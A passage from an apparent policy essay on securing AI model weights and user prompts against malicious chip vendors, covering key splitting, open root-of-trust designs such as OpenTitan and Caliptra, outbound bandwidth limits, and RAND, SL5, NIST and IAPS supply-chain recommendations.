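Splitting a key is fairly cheap. The owner pays for a second set of devices and for staff who can run both sets, but a server needs the key only when it loads the model, so the extra step doesn't slow down each prompt. Splitting the key doesn't protect against a forged attestation report, because two sound HSMs that trust the same processor vendor will both accept the forgery.

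An owner also cannot split the computation in this way, because any vendor's processor or accelerator has to hold readable weights and prompts while the model runs. Using processors from two vendors in different servers would increase the risk to the weights, since either vendor's flaw could expose a full copy. If each vendor has the same illustrative 2% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious would be about 4%. Users' prompts would be somewhat better protected, because a flaw from one vendor would affect only the requests that its servers handled.

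### Open designs for the root of trust

Chip makers can open the design of their existing root of trust instead of adding a second closed one. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched in 2019, is an open-source design for a complete security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 as an open-source block that a company can build into a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. Caliptra holds the keys that identify the chip and measures the first firmware that the chip loads.

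With an open design, researchers can study how a chip protects its root secret before anyone depends on the chip. They could have looked for a weakness like the one in Milan without reverse-engineering the chip. Anyone can also build the open firmware and compute the reference value independently of the vendor. This openness makes it riskier to plant a flaw in the root of trust, though reviewers could still miss a well-disguised one.

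A published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, but it lets the buyer see the logic without the vendor's permission, which removes one obstacle to comparing a chip with its design. The buyer still lacks the physical layout, which depends on the factory's confidential cell designs. When Caliptra, an open design, is built into a GPU, the rest of the GPU remains closed, and Caliptra can correctly attest firmware that leaks every prompt.

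### Limiting what can leave

Attestation can't expose an unmeasured implant, but the operator can make theft harder by restricting outgoing data. RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world.

A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. Over an ordinary data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second, an attacker could send out a copy in 80 seconds. If hardware limited the outgoing link to one megabyte a second, which is enough for a great deal of text, sending the copy would take more than eleven days even if it used the whole link. An implant that used only 1% of the link to stay hidden would need about three years.

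The limit does little to protect users' prompts, because a 10,000-character prompt would leave in a hundredth of a second. It also does little to protect keys, because a 256-bit master key is only 32 bytes. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage needs only that key to decrypt them, so the limit also has to cover the encrypted copies. Any implant with its own radio would bypass the limit.

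### What SL5 planners advise on suppliers

RAND's top two security levels require more than a key that stays inside the TEE. According to the summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE must also protect against physical attacks, which current server TEEs don't fully do, and it must run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit is meant to check how the code behaves, which attestation can't establish.

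The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues makes supply chains one of five areas of work, alongside networks, buildings, machines and staff. Its 43 requirements focus on measures that take years to arrange, including hardware procurement, because an operator can't add them quickly once a model becomes valuable enough to steal. For suppliers, it builds on NIST's existing guidance on supply-chain risk.

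Under the standard's chapter on *security architecture*, an accelerator should have its own root of trust and be able to deny the host access to its memory, whatever software the host runs. It should also encrypt its links to other accelerators and resist physical tampering. These protections would reduce the damage from a malicious processor or hypervisor, but would concentrate more trust in the accelerator's maker. Current products fall short of these requirements, so operators need the chip makers' cooperation. The group behind the standard has more than 50 participants, including chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

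Governments can also influence what vendors offer. In hardware security recommendations released in September, NIST (2026) called for components that buyers can verify and suggested procurement rules as one way to reward vendors who supply them. It also called for continuous testing with fuzzing, formal methods and AI-assisted analysis.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, advises governments to map which data-centre components come from China and then reduce their dependence on those components. This would make it harder for China's intelligence services to tamper with components at the factory. It would do nothing about a vendor that works with another government, or about Chinese hackers who break into an American vendor, as Juniper's investigators believed had happened at Juniper.
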